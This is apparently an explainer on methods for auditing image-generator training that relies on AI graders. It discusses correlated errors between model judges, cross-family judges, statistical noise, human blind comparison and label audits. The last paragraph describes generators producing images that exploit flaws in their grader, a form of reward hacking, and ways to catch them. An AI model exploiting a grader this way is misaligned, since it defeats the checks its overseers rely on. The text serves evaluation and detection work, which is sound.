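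*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of language models that judged the same written claims, and suggests that the correlation may be higher when one model judges what another has generated. Replacing the models' written answers with classifiers trained on their internal states reduced the share of false claims that both judges accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The classifiers were more accurate but no more independent, since their errors had a correlation of 0.28. A more accurate second judge still helps, because two judges can't both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong alone.

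### Checks for a sound study

The easiest check is to score the images with a judge from a different model family that played no part in the reward or in choosing settings. A gain that appears only when the judge is from the grader's own family is suspect. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) scores one benchmark separately with Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-38B. It also uses the InternVL model to answer four yes-or-no questions about every test image to detect visual styles that the prompt didn't request. Such questions can reveal side effects that a judge of prompt-following would miss.

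A higher score can also be due to chance. With one image per prompt, the paper's benchmark score had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for a FLUX.2 model. Averaging four images per prompt halved this. In *ReCAST* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash compared two versions of a generator on 1,000 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders. The new method won between 47.8% and 65.4% of the comparisons, depending on how training weighted the rewards. The margin of error with 1,000 prompts is about three points, so the lowest result is consistent with no difference between the two versions.

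Blind comparison by people is the best test of preference and the only one that doesn't depend on another model. The raters shouldn't know which generator made which image, and the order should vary. Kamath and colleagues asked separately whether an image matched its prompt and whether its objects were well formed, which helps keep raters from judging an image correct because it looks good. Human labels need checking too. Kan and colleagues had three experts re-examine GenAI-Bench, an older set of image pairs, and kept only the pairs on which all three confirmed the original label. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 73.9% to 84.8%. Some of the rise comes from dropping difficult pairs, but the team had also found wrong labels and mismatched images.

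Researchers can check measurable properties with a text reader, an object counter or a depth estimator that the reward did not use. They can also test the grader before training, with altered pictures or with pairs of clean and malformed images like the 202 that Hong and colleagues collected. If the grader can't detect a defect such as a fifth leg, it won't discourage that defect during training.

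Finally, a person should look at the images with the highest rewards. If 1% of a generator's images exploit the grader, a random sample of 50 has a 39% chance of containing any of them. If those images also score highest, the top 50 out of 5,000 will all be exploits. The next images to inspect are those on which the grader and an independent judge disagree most, since at least one of them must be wrong about each image.
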